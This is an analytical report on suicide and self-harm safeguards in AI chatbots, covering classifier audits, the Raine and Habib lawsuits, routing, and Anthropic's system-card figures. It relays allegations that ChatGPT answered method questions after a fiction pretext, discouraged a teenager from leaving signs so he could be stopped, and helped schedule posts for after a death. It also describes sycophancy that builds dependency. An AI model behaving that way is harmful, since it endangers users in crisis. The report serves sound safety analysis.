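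The researchers then added a classifier, a second model to check the classifier's flags, and written instructions given to the chatbot whenever a risk was confirmed. The estimates rose to 89% and 88%. The system also raised false alarms in about 15% of the harmless conversations, a rate that the earlier MindGuard experiment did not measure. Nobody has rated Ash's 77 successes in this way. Neither study shows whether a helpline number helps the person who sees it.

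### Audits of other chatbots in use

Comparable audits are rare. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies found in searches up to July 2025. Only one was a real-world implementation, and only two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events. In one of those two, a trial of the Therabot chatbot, clinicians supervised every reply and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Such supervision can catch mistakes that a crisis classifier isn't designed to detect, but Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that it could work on a large scale.

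Hull and colleagues did a second, smaller audit of Ash among 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The classifier flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had pointed the user to appropriate resources in all 76. Clinicians also reviewed 1,200 random sessions and found no crises that the classifier had missed.

By the rule of three, the classifier could still have missed a crisis in as many as 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 of the 7,493, which would be one in five of the sessions with a crisis. In the larger audit, the classifier missed 80 confirmed cases in 20,000 sessions. At that rate, the clinicians should have found about five missed cases. They most likely didn't because the smaller study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, though Slingshot may also have improved the classifier in the meantime.

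*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a study of a different chatbot, Sona, with a measure of risk that did not depend on what people typed to it. The study's 650 adults, who had at least mild symptoms, first answered a standard depression questionnaire, and 133 of them reported having had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in the past two weeks. Over the next 30 days, a classifier built on Claude Opus 4.7 read each finished conversation and alerted clinicians if it found signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others.

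The classifier raised 50 alerts. On a separate set of test conversations labeled by experts, it caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 clearly harmless ones. Clinicians reread the available conversations of participants who had reported suicidal thoughts or triggered a chat alert, and found no further active cases that needed an alert. But Glasner and colleagues say they could not measure how many disclosures the classifier missed, because they did not check everyone's conversations. They also don't report how Sona replied in the 50 conversations, so the study can't show whether the model and the classifier failed together.

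Because the classifier runs after a conversation ends, it can't improve Sona's replies, and its value depends on whether someone can reach the user. On average, clinicians first tried to reach users about 11 minutes after an alert, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people who had triggered one through the chat or the questionnaire. Eight of the 50 chat alerts came at the weekend, when the clinicians weren't working.

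Clinicians judged one participant to be at acute risk. This person had reported suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire and had not responded to calls, emails or texts. A month later the questionnaire triggered another alert, and this time the person answered a text message and described concrete plans. The clinician contacted the local crisis service, and police made a welfare check. The alerts came from the questionnaire. An audit based only on transcripts, like the one of Ash, would miss a risk that someone never mentions to the chatbot.

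## Court records and users' accounts

The audit of Ash counted outcomes by session, whereas court filings can describe one person's conversations over many months and include claims about what each safeguard did. The most detailed public example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their account of the conversations and of OpenAI's systems remains an allegation until a court rules on it.

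### What the moderation system detected

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system, an external classifier, scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that the user was 16. Yet according to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

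If that is accurate, much of the failure came after detection. Even with a threshold of 90%, the classifier would have triggered an action 23 times if OpenAI had attached one. Lowering the threshold without attaching an action would only have produced more flags.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have taken suitable action, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text. But refusing to supply a whole book looks like trained behavior, and the lawyers themselves cite OpenAI's description of how it trains models to refuse. The example doesn't show that a classifier could have ended a conversation about suicide, or that ending it would have been the right response.

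The rise in flags was probably stronger evidence than any single flag. The lawyers put his use at more than 300 chats a day by April, so 20 flags a week would have been about 1% of the total. They write that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations and that doing so "would have revealed" the warning signs. This implies that OpenAI's system flagged individual messages but missed the pattern because it did not analyze whole conversations.

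A few hours before his mother found him, Raine uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and it scored 0% for self-harm risk. A classifier can miss the risk in an image when it scores the image without the surrounding conversation.

The lawyers present all these scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but the paragraphs containing the scores do not explain how the lawyers obtained them. The lawyers attribute the 0% to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If they ran the messages through that tool after his death, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, not what the company knew.

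The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that lists the tool's accuracy on self-harm content as up to 99.8%. That figure means little, because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.05% of messages contain such content, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time.

### What the model recognized

The quoted replies suggest that ChatGPT itself often detected the danger. When Raine asked in March 2025 whether it considered him suicidal, it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. The table lists detection and response separately for four of the alleged events.

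| Alleged event | Was the risk detected? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 377 messages over several months | Yes, by the moderation system | No conversation stopped |
| Messages saying he would die that night | Yes, by the model | Gentle suggestions to seek help, then more conversation |
| A question about a method, which he then explained as fiction | Yes, by the model at first | Crisis resources, then an answer to the question |
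| The final photograph and messages | Not in the photograph, by the moderation system; yes, by the model | A technical answer with expressions of sympathy |

In the third case, the lawyers say ChatGPT itself had given Raine the excuse by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. Similar pretexts weakened many models in the experiments by Stamatis and colleagues.

In the final exchange, ChatGPT wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." It then answered his question. That reply would have passed a test that checked only whether the model had noticed the risk.

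ChatGPT also allegedly discouraged him from getting help. He wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered their conversation as the first place where someone would really see him. A filter for dangerous instructions would miss this reply because it contains none. To recognize the harm, a classifier would have to evaluate the reply together with his message about wanting to be stopped.

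A classifier that scored ChatGPT's replies might have worked better for the technical answers than one that scored his messages, because the replies contained the dangerous details whatever reason he gave for asking. Blocking those replies would then have withheld the details, but adding a banner would not have.

### The rules the model was meant to follow

The family also blames the behavior guidelines used to train ChatGPT. Under a July 2022 version, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the guidance for conversations about suicide. According to TIME, under the new guidance the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI chose to prioritize engagement.

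The older rule was narrower than the lawyers suggest. It prohibited content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which would not obviously cover a teenager who wrote that life felt meaningless. There are also medical reasons for a chatbot to keep talking. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and professor at Brown University, told Fortune (2025) that a chatbot should not refuse every question containing the word "suicide". The new guidance may have set a reasonable goal that the model failed to meet because OpenAI trained it badly.

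An allegation more damaging to the case for trained-in judgment comes from Edelson PC, which says the guidelines told ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users what they meant. If so, OpenAI gave up one of the main advantages a model has over a classifier, which is that it can ask a question and change its answer based on the reply.

The lawyers also point out that Raine's use rose steeply after OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025. The timing alone is not enough to show that the new rules caused the rise, because his condition was deteriorating over the same months and it is not possible to tell from a change in published guidance when or how much the model's training changed.

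### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its defense on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI added that he had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. LexisNexis, relaying an NBC report, quotes OpenAI as also blaming misuse and unauthorized use of ChatGPT.

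OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

ChatGPT may have both referred Raine to help more than 100 times and written everything his family alleges. Some of his worst conversations might have met the standard of the Ash audit, which looked only for crisis resources.

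His earlier suicidal thoughts support OpenAI's argument about causation, since they show he was at risk before he used ChatGPT. But they also make him the kind of user these safeguards exist to protect, so they do little to excuse a safeguard's failure.

On August 26, 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI had published a statement called *Helping people when they need it most*. It acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". As an example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks the rules. The family's lawyers treat this as a confession of what happened to Raine. It is a general admission, though, and doesn't establish that long conversations caused the particular replies he received. (GPT-4o's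 much weaker scores on multi-turn tests than on single prompts make that explanation plausible.)

OpenAI also admitted a weakness in the external safeguard. It attributed some gaps to cases where "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", in a passage of the statement quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. OpenAI had therefore acknowledged failures of both kinds of safeguard before any court had examined them.

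A case like this can show that a failure is possible and at which step it happened. If the transcripts are as the family quotes them, no developer can assume that a model which recognizes suicidal intent will also respond safely. But the case cannot show how often this happens, because people who received similar replies and lived rarely sue, and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend leave no court record. Even complete transcripts could not settle whether a different reply would have saved him.

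### The litigation in December 2026

The rulings so far concern how to organize the lawsuits. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 California cases, including the Raines', under one judge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases pending that judge's appointment. It did not decide whether any safeguard was defective.

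Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the coordinated cases. In August, he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1.

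A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families could win under strict product liability by proving that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI had been careless. They could argue that a classifier that triggers no effective action and a model trained to flatter are both design defects. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. The families also accuse the company of negligence, a claim that doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a product.

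Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT to respond better to distress. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A crisis classifier would be unlikely to flag a discussion of Greek philosophy, even if it was making a boy feel hopeless.

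The later messages were much more explicit. According to the lawsuit, he asked in March whether he should kill himself, and in April he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death. The San Francisco Focal reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT complied. That would match a failure Transluce saw in simulations, in which recent models treated preparations for suicide as a practical task. Either safeguard should be able to recognize a request to schedule posts for after the user's death.

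Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Habib had no history of mental health problems. At the same time, the group filed two other lawsuits for adults, now recovering, who say months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. If their accounts are right, a classifier limited to suicide and self-harm could have worked perfectly and still missed the main danger to them. In February, OpenAI had asked the public to reserve judgment on such cases because first filings often leave out important circumstances.

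On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

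The states allege that users can easily get around some guardrails and that OpenAI does too little to find out whether a user is a child. They also allege that the models build dependency through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, which is a complaint about training. Because the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, a court might rule on it without deciding which safeguard failed in a given conversation.

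### How refusals and referrals feel to users

Court records include allegations that chatbots did too little to interrupt dangerous conversations, but interviews with other users show that interruptions can also hurt. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI chatbots for their mental health. Most described good experiences, and many valued having somewhere to talk without being judged. But some felt rejected when a safety response interrupted them at a vulnerable moment.

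The participants wanted guardrails improved, not removed. Siddals and colleagues question the common assumption that a scripted reply and a referral are the safest way to answer someone in crisis. Their evidence gives reason to doubt that assumption but is not enough to establish another rule. People who volunteer to discuss their use of a chatbot are more likely to have found it helpful, and interviews cannot show whether a referral made someone safer even though they resented it.

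*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 53 written accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. Many of the users had no access to a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The experts considered human contact essential, so Ajmani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should prepare people to reach out to another person.

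Those motives help explain why a referral can sound like a dismissal. Someone who opens ChatGPT at night because she can't bear to wake a friend already knows she could talk to a person. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association describes the same fear of being a burden in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike a banner, a well-trained model could ask what is stopping her and suggest a text line if she is afraid to speak aloud.

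These accounts don't clearly distinguish the two safeguards. A user who receives a stock paragraph with a phone number usually can't tell whether a filter inserted it or the model learned to write it. Complaints about "guardrails" may therefore be about poor training. A banner beside a warm reply might also feel very different from a refusal that replaces the reply, but few accounts compare the two.

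### The reaction to routing

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* described OpenAI's September 2025 routing plan as one of several responses to reports of suicides and delusions. When testing began later that month, many people who had chosen GPT-4o objected that ChatGPT had switched them to another model without telling them. Some said they had written nothing alarming. Nick Turley responded to this anger by explaining how the routing worked, and Willison reproduced his explanation.

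The complaints show that some users noticed the change and disliked it, but they are weak evidence of whether routing protected people. If the routing detector was as imprecise as the crisis classifier in the earlier example, most complaints would come from people who did not need the switch, even if it helped nearly everyone who did.

The anger of users who did need routing is harder to interpret. Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o, and emotional dependence is one of the risks that OpenAI wanted to reduce. One person might hate losing a flattering companion but be better off without it. Another might have finally started to describe suicidal thoughts when the chatbot's voice changed. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to compare what happened to similar users with and without routing. The improvements it has published concern the quality of replies, not what happened to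 users.

### Whether a helpline number leads to help

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. She had told neither her parents nor her therapist that she was suicidal. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop, and her mother later shared them with NPR. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others, but the record does not show whether she would have told anyone else if she had never used ChatGPT.

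Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess the risk and arrange care. Someone given only a phone number still has to make that connection alone, while in crisis.

The most relevant experiment predates ChatGPT. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied Koko, then a peer support app, in *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform*. A classifier identified posts that suggested a crisis, and the app offered the users crisis services. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use these services. Those who were reluctant most often said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

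The researchers had randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange about whatever was keeping them from seeking help. At a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in this group than among those who had received only the referrals. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 people would otherwise have used a service, for example, about 37 would have done so after the exchange.

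Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and people who had sought help may have been more willing to reply. Both groups received referrals, so the trial cannot show how many people seek help because they saw one. It also did not measure whether the services prevented suicide attempts.

Still, the trial is better evidence than a count of displayed banners, because it randomly varied what happened after detection and recorded what people said they did next. An external classifier identified the people at risk, and a brief conversation about their reluctance led more of them to act. That conversation was scripted. A chatbot with good judgment could adapt it to the person, but a developer would need a new trial to know whether that worked better.

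## Do filters weaken the incentive to train better judgment?

A company that can add a crisis banner in a few weeks may feel less pressure to spend months training its chatbot to respond well to people in crisis. If so, even a banner that works could do some harm by making that training less likely.

### How an outer layer could displace training

The argument begins with how a developer measures its product. Suppose a model working alone fails in 40 of 100 difficult test conversations. The developer adds an outer layer, such as a classifier or a set of instructions, that prevents 85% of those failures, so the finished product fails in six.

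Its engineers could also retrain the model so that 20 conversations go badly instead of 40. Without the outer layer, this would prevent 20 failures. If the layer still prevents 85% of failures, retraining would reduce them only from six to three. Retraining takes the same effort in both cases, but the visible gain is much smaller with the layer in place, so a manager with few engineers may move them to a problem where the product still fails often.

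If m is the share of conversations in which the model fails, and c is the share of those failures that the outer layer rescues, then:

product failure rate = m(1 − c)

If a filter catches a fraction c of the model's failures, lowering the model's failure rate by one percentage point lowers the product's failure rate by only 1 − c points. The more failures the filter catches, the less the product seems to gain from training the model.

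A filter weakens the incentive to train better judgment only if the developer judges itself by the finished product, the filter is cheaper or quicker than training, and it improves the same conversations that training would have. If the six remaining failures all involve users whose delusions the chatbot has been confirming, and the filter can't detect delusions, training aimed at those users keeps its full value.

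The layer must also work about as well on a poor model as on a good one. A banner meets this condition because it appears whatever the model writes. Routing doesn't, because it needs a better model to send people to, and neither does an instruction, which works only if the model has learned to follow it. Better training can increase the share of failures that routing and instructions correct, which gives the developer a reason to do more training.

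Finally, filters weaken the incentive only if customers, courts and regulators put little pressure on the developer over the model itself. Business customers who buy the model without the filter have an obvious reason to complain about poor judgment, if they test for it.

A badly chosen metric further weakens the incentive to train better judgment. If a developer counts every conversation with a banner as safe, the filter appears to protect people who still received dangerous replies. Retraining the model then seems to add almost no benefit, even though it would help those people a great deal.

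### Who would pay for it

People who use the same model through another company's app are the most exposed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had the Claude.ai system prompt, but in 58% through the API with no system prompt. The failure rate was therefore about ten times as high without the prompt, which is how the model runs if a company builds a tutoring or companionship app on Claude and adds nothing.

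Such a company can write its own instructions or copy from the ones Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic encourages it to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. But the company first has to realize that it needs them, and the founder of a small study app may never have considered that a user could be suicidal.

One simple gap is an outdated phone number. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) has closed its helpline, and the Claude.ai system prompt directs Claude to a different organization's line instead. Anthropic warned that without that prompt, the model might still mention the NEDA line. Someone with bulimia could therefore get a working number on Claude.ai and a disconnected one in another app that uses the same model.

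Children may be especially affected. Claude.ai is for adults only, but Anthropic lets business customers serve minors if they meet additional requirements. A 13-year-old using Claude under Anthropic's rules is therefore using it in a business customer's product, without the instructions that raised the score to 96%.

Users of the developer's own app could also be worse off if the filter doesn't cover their problem. A suicide banner does nothing for someone who is becoming dependent on the chatbot, and it harms them if it delays training that would have helped.

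### Reasons to expect the opposite

A classifier can also make training easier, because it finds the rare conversations that engineers need. In the earlier calculation for MindGuard, with one risky message in a thousand, the classifier flagged 319 of 10,000 messages, and nine of those were real risk cases. An expert would have to read about 1,000 random messages to find one real case, but only about 35 flagged ones. To collect 500 cases for a training set, she would have to read about half a million random messages, or fewer than 18,000 flagged ones.

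Anthropic does something similar in cybersecurity, where it tested its safeguards on examples from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Using flagged conversations to train a model's replies to people in distress would go further, and those conversations are much more private than computer code.

A training set made from flags also has a technical drawback, because it leaves out whatever the classifier missed. If the classifier misses people who hint at suicide through jokes, the model isn't trained on such cases, and the two safeguards become more likely to miss the same people. A developer would have to add cases from other sources, such as user complaints and random samples.

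Developers can also keep the model's weaknesses visible by testing it without its outer layers. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, for example, give scores both with and without the system prompt. A manager who sees both scores will see that retraining prevented 20 failures in the bare model, even if the product's score improved by only three points. But reporting both scores doesn't force anyone to act on the lower one.

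A banner may even allow better replies. If the helpline number is certain to appear on the screen, the model can skip reciting it and ask what happened tonight. Ash sometimes works this way, continuing an ordinary therapeutic conversation while its classifier shows the banner. People who felt rejected by a scripted referral might prefer that.

A model keeps its trained behavior in every product that uses it. A developer who trained a model to rely on a banner to show the helpline would also be selling that model to companies that have no banner. It would be safer to train the model to give crisis resources by default and tell it in the system prompt when a banner is already showing. Even then the banner has to be dependable, and the one on Claude.ai does not reappear for about two hours after it has been shown.

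### Anthropic's reasoning about rigid rules

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, contains a separate argument for keeping scripts out of training. It acknowledges that rules make behavior predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to talk the model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic therefore prefers to cultivate judgment in most matters and keeps absolute rules for a few extreme dangers.

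The constitution then claims that training a model to follow a rule may teach it more than the rule. For example, if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this is not in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person it is talking to. It might then behave that way in conversations the rule never covered.

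A woman might write that she has just left her therapist's office and wants to talk about what she realized there. Under the rule, the model gets a reward for telling her to see a therapist. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded reply, and a habit of ignoring what she said and giving a safe stock answer would produce that reply very reliably. The same habit would produce bad replies about divorce, debt and illness.

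The constitution presents this as reasoning about how models learn and cites no experiment with people in distress. If the reasoning is right, it supports external classifiers as well as judgment. Some duties are mechanical, such as making a current phone number available, and a banner can carry them out without training the model to follow a rigid rule.

Moving instructions from the system prompt into training can complicate matters. "Never suggest a substitute for self-harm" does little lasting damage in a prompt, because the developer can delete it. Training it in as a reflex may have unintended side effects. Training the model to understand why suggesting substitutes is doubtful should be safer, but it is slower.

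Another passage of the constitution gives some support to the worry about incentives. Anthropic writes that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the companies that build on Claude often have their own. The passage is about people who want to do harm, and it is meant to stop Claude from refusing reasonable requests out of excessive fear. But a model that learned to count on other safeguards in conversations about self-harm would be relying on safeguards that a small study app may not have.

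### The regression in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's 2026 system cards are the best public record for testing these arguments. Their evidence mainly concerns the system prompt rather than classifiers, and Anthropic ran at least the July and September tests without the classifiers and probes it uses in production. But a system prompt, like a classifier, is an easy fix made outside training, so the same argument about incentives should apply to it.

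The June card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different restrictions on subjects such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's experts judged the model's handling of suicide and self-harm slightly weaker overall than that of two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. It was better at acknowledging hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change, but it more often suggested physical substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and more often introduced a diagnosis the user had not mentioned. It described self-harm as an effective way of coping, and validated users' reasons for avoiding professional help, about as often as Mythos Preview had.

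Before the release, Anthropic rewrote parts of the Claude.ai system prompt to deal with all four behaviors. The new wording reduced substitute suggestions and diagnoses. It helped only partly with responses that validated avoiding help, and it had less effect on statements that self-harm works. Anthropic said it was working to address the problems in training for future models.

The table shows the share of simulated conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout, with Anthropic's margins of error. The models are listed in order of release, and each model's figures come from the first of the three cards (June, July and September) that includes it.

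| Multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm | Bare model | With Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not on Claude.ai |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 (June) | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 (July) | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

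The system prompt clearly helped, improving Fable 5's result by 38 percentage points, far more than the margins of error can explain. The regression is less certain. A margin of 14 points suggests a test of only about 50 conversations. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 12-point gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 has a margin of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. The case for a regression therefore depends heavily on what the experts found when they read the conversations.

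Scores from other cards don't help much, because Anthropic keeps revising the tests. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April card for Mythos Preview, gives that model 94% on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the June table gives it 70%. Most of the gap between April's 94% and June's 58% would therefore come from the change in the test.

### Whether the training fix came

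Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the bare model scored 69%, eight points above Opus 4.8, a difference again within the margins of error. Opus 5 still sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm, and it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to speculate about diagnoses. Its replies were often too long for someone struggling. Anthropic again changed the system prompt, telling Claude to avoid naming methods and to be brief where appropriate. Opus 5 probably came too soon to show much effect from the promise in June, since its training data ran to May.

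Fable 5.1, from September, is a fairer test because it directly succeeded Fable 5. Its bare score on the multi-turn test was 60%, against 58% for Fable 5, which is no measurable improvement after about three months. But Anthropic reports that the experts found the new model suggested substitutes less often, was more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and better distinguished those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. It still tended to imply that self-harm works as a way of coping, and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic added to the system prompt, which only partly fixed these problems.

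These details don't fit the incentive argument well, because they are the reverse of what it implies. If Anthropic had neglected whatever the system prompt could already fix, the substitute suggestions, which the prompt had reduced, should have persisted in the bare model. The statements about coping, which the prompt had barely affected, should have received the most attention in training. More likely, some habits are easier to change than others, whatever the method. To show sympathy for someone who says cutting brings relief, a model has to acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the act, which is difficult to teach.

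Other results in the same card fit the incentive argument much better. The next table compares failures on single requests, where a failure is a reply that could have contributed to harm.

| Share of risky requests with a harmful reply | Fable 5, bare | Fable 5.1, bare | Fable 5, Claude.ai | Fable 5.1, Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All subjects | 3.06% | 5.33% | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Disordered eating | 2.12% | 4.31% | 0.36% | 0.57% |
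| Suicide and self-harm | 0.66% | 0.70% | 0.09% | 0% |

Across all subjects, the bare model's failures rose by about three quarters, while the product's failure rate barely changed. On disordered eating, the bare model's failures doubled, and the small rise on Claude.ai was within the margin of error. As the incentive argument describes, the outer layer made a worse model look as good as the old one, so a manager who watched only the product would have had no reason to notice the decline.

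Requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of the fall from the previous release, Opus 5. In June, Anthropic had used the system prompt to tell Claude not to give details such as doses, even to reduce the harm of drug use, and had said that training the model to make this distinction was a priority. Yet in September the bare model would refuse to name a dose and then explain how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports another slight decline on single harmful requests, again mainly those about illegal drugs. On mental health, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5.

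In this one case, a promised training fix was still missing from two later models, but the system prompt may not be the reason. Anthropic graded these replies strictly, and many of those that failed actively discouraged drug use. Fable 5.1 also refused none of the harmless requests in the general test, compared with 0.34% on Claude.ai, so its behavior without the system prompt may result from training against unnecessary refusals. Some customers would want that behavior. A clinic that serves people who inject drugs, for example, needs a model that will discuss safer injection, and it can't easily remove a caution that the developer has trained in. It can be sensible to keep the model permissive and put the restrictions in the consumer product's instructions, provided that every other company knows it has to write its own.

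The scores end in September, so they can't show whether training closed the gap in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9.

### OpenAI did both at once

OpenAI's record gives less support to the idea that outer layers displace training, because the company planned to improve the model before it announced routing and still carried out the plan afterward. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was already working on better tests and stronger safety for users in distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. It announced routing in September and deployed the retrained model on October 3.

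Routing and retraining also depended on each other. Retraining GPT-5 Instant let OpenAI route sensitive conversations to it instead of to slower reasoning models. When the company later stopped routing on its cheapest plans, it cited the newer model's safety scores. Better training thus gave OpenAI grounds to remove an external safeguard, the reverse of what the incentive argument predicts. The 2026 safety summaries again combined an external component with new training.

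But OpenAI was under exceptional pressure from the Raine lawsuit and from news reports of suicides and delusions. A company under that kind of pressure tends to try everything at once, so its behavior is weak evidence of what a developer does when a filter works and nobody is complaining. It also doesn't show how much more OpenAI would have retrained the model without routing.

No study has isolated the effect of outer layers on how much developers invest in training. A researcher would need to know how a company divided its staff and computing power before and after it added a filter, and to have the same figures for a similar company, or a similar kind of risk, without one. Companies do not publish those figures. The gap in scores between a bare model and a finished product is a poor substitute, because it can grow either when the outer layer improves or when the model gets worse. Sonnet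 4.6 had a gap of only eight points in the June table, but it had the lowest score of the tested models on Claude.ai.

### What crisis-protocol laws reward

Laws can change a developer's incentives more directly than a filter does. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition may include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators may not let these chatbots talk with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service.

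The duty to prevent harmful content covers what the chatbot writes, so a company can't satisfy the law by placing a banner above a reply that encourages suicide. The law doesn't require a separate classifier to produce the notification, but the notification is the only measure it specifies. A company can also use its logs to prove when a banner appeared much more easily than it can prove that its chatbot asked a good question.

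The reporting rule adds to this effect. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. It isn't clear what a good count would be. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, the classifier flagged 51,230 people, while a perfect one would have flagged 1,500. If each flag produced one notification, the imperfect classifier would produce a count 34 times as high, and an official who took the count as a sign of diligence would prefer it. The count also excludes the 195 people that classifier missed and everything the chatbot wrote after the notification.

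New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, including a notification that refers the user to a crisis service. "Address" could cover a thoughtful reply, but the law doesn't describe one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A missing notification clearly violates the law, but a cold or sycophantic reply after the notification would be hard to penalize under this wording.

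Legislators have good reasons to write laws this way. They can't specify a good conversation with a suicidal person when clinicians disagree about what that is, and a required notification guarantees a minimum from companies that would otherwise do nothing. The requirement also covers small apps built on a bare model. A compulsory banner helps their users, who have the most to lose if the model's developer has relied on its own external filters.

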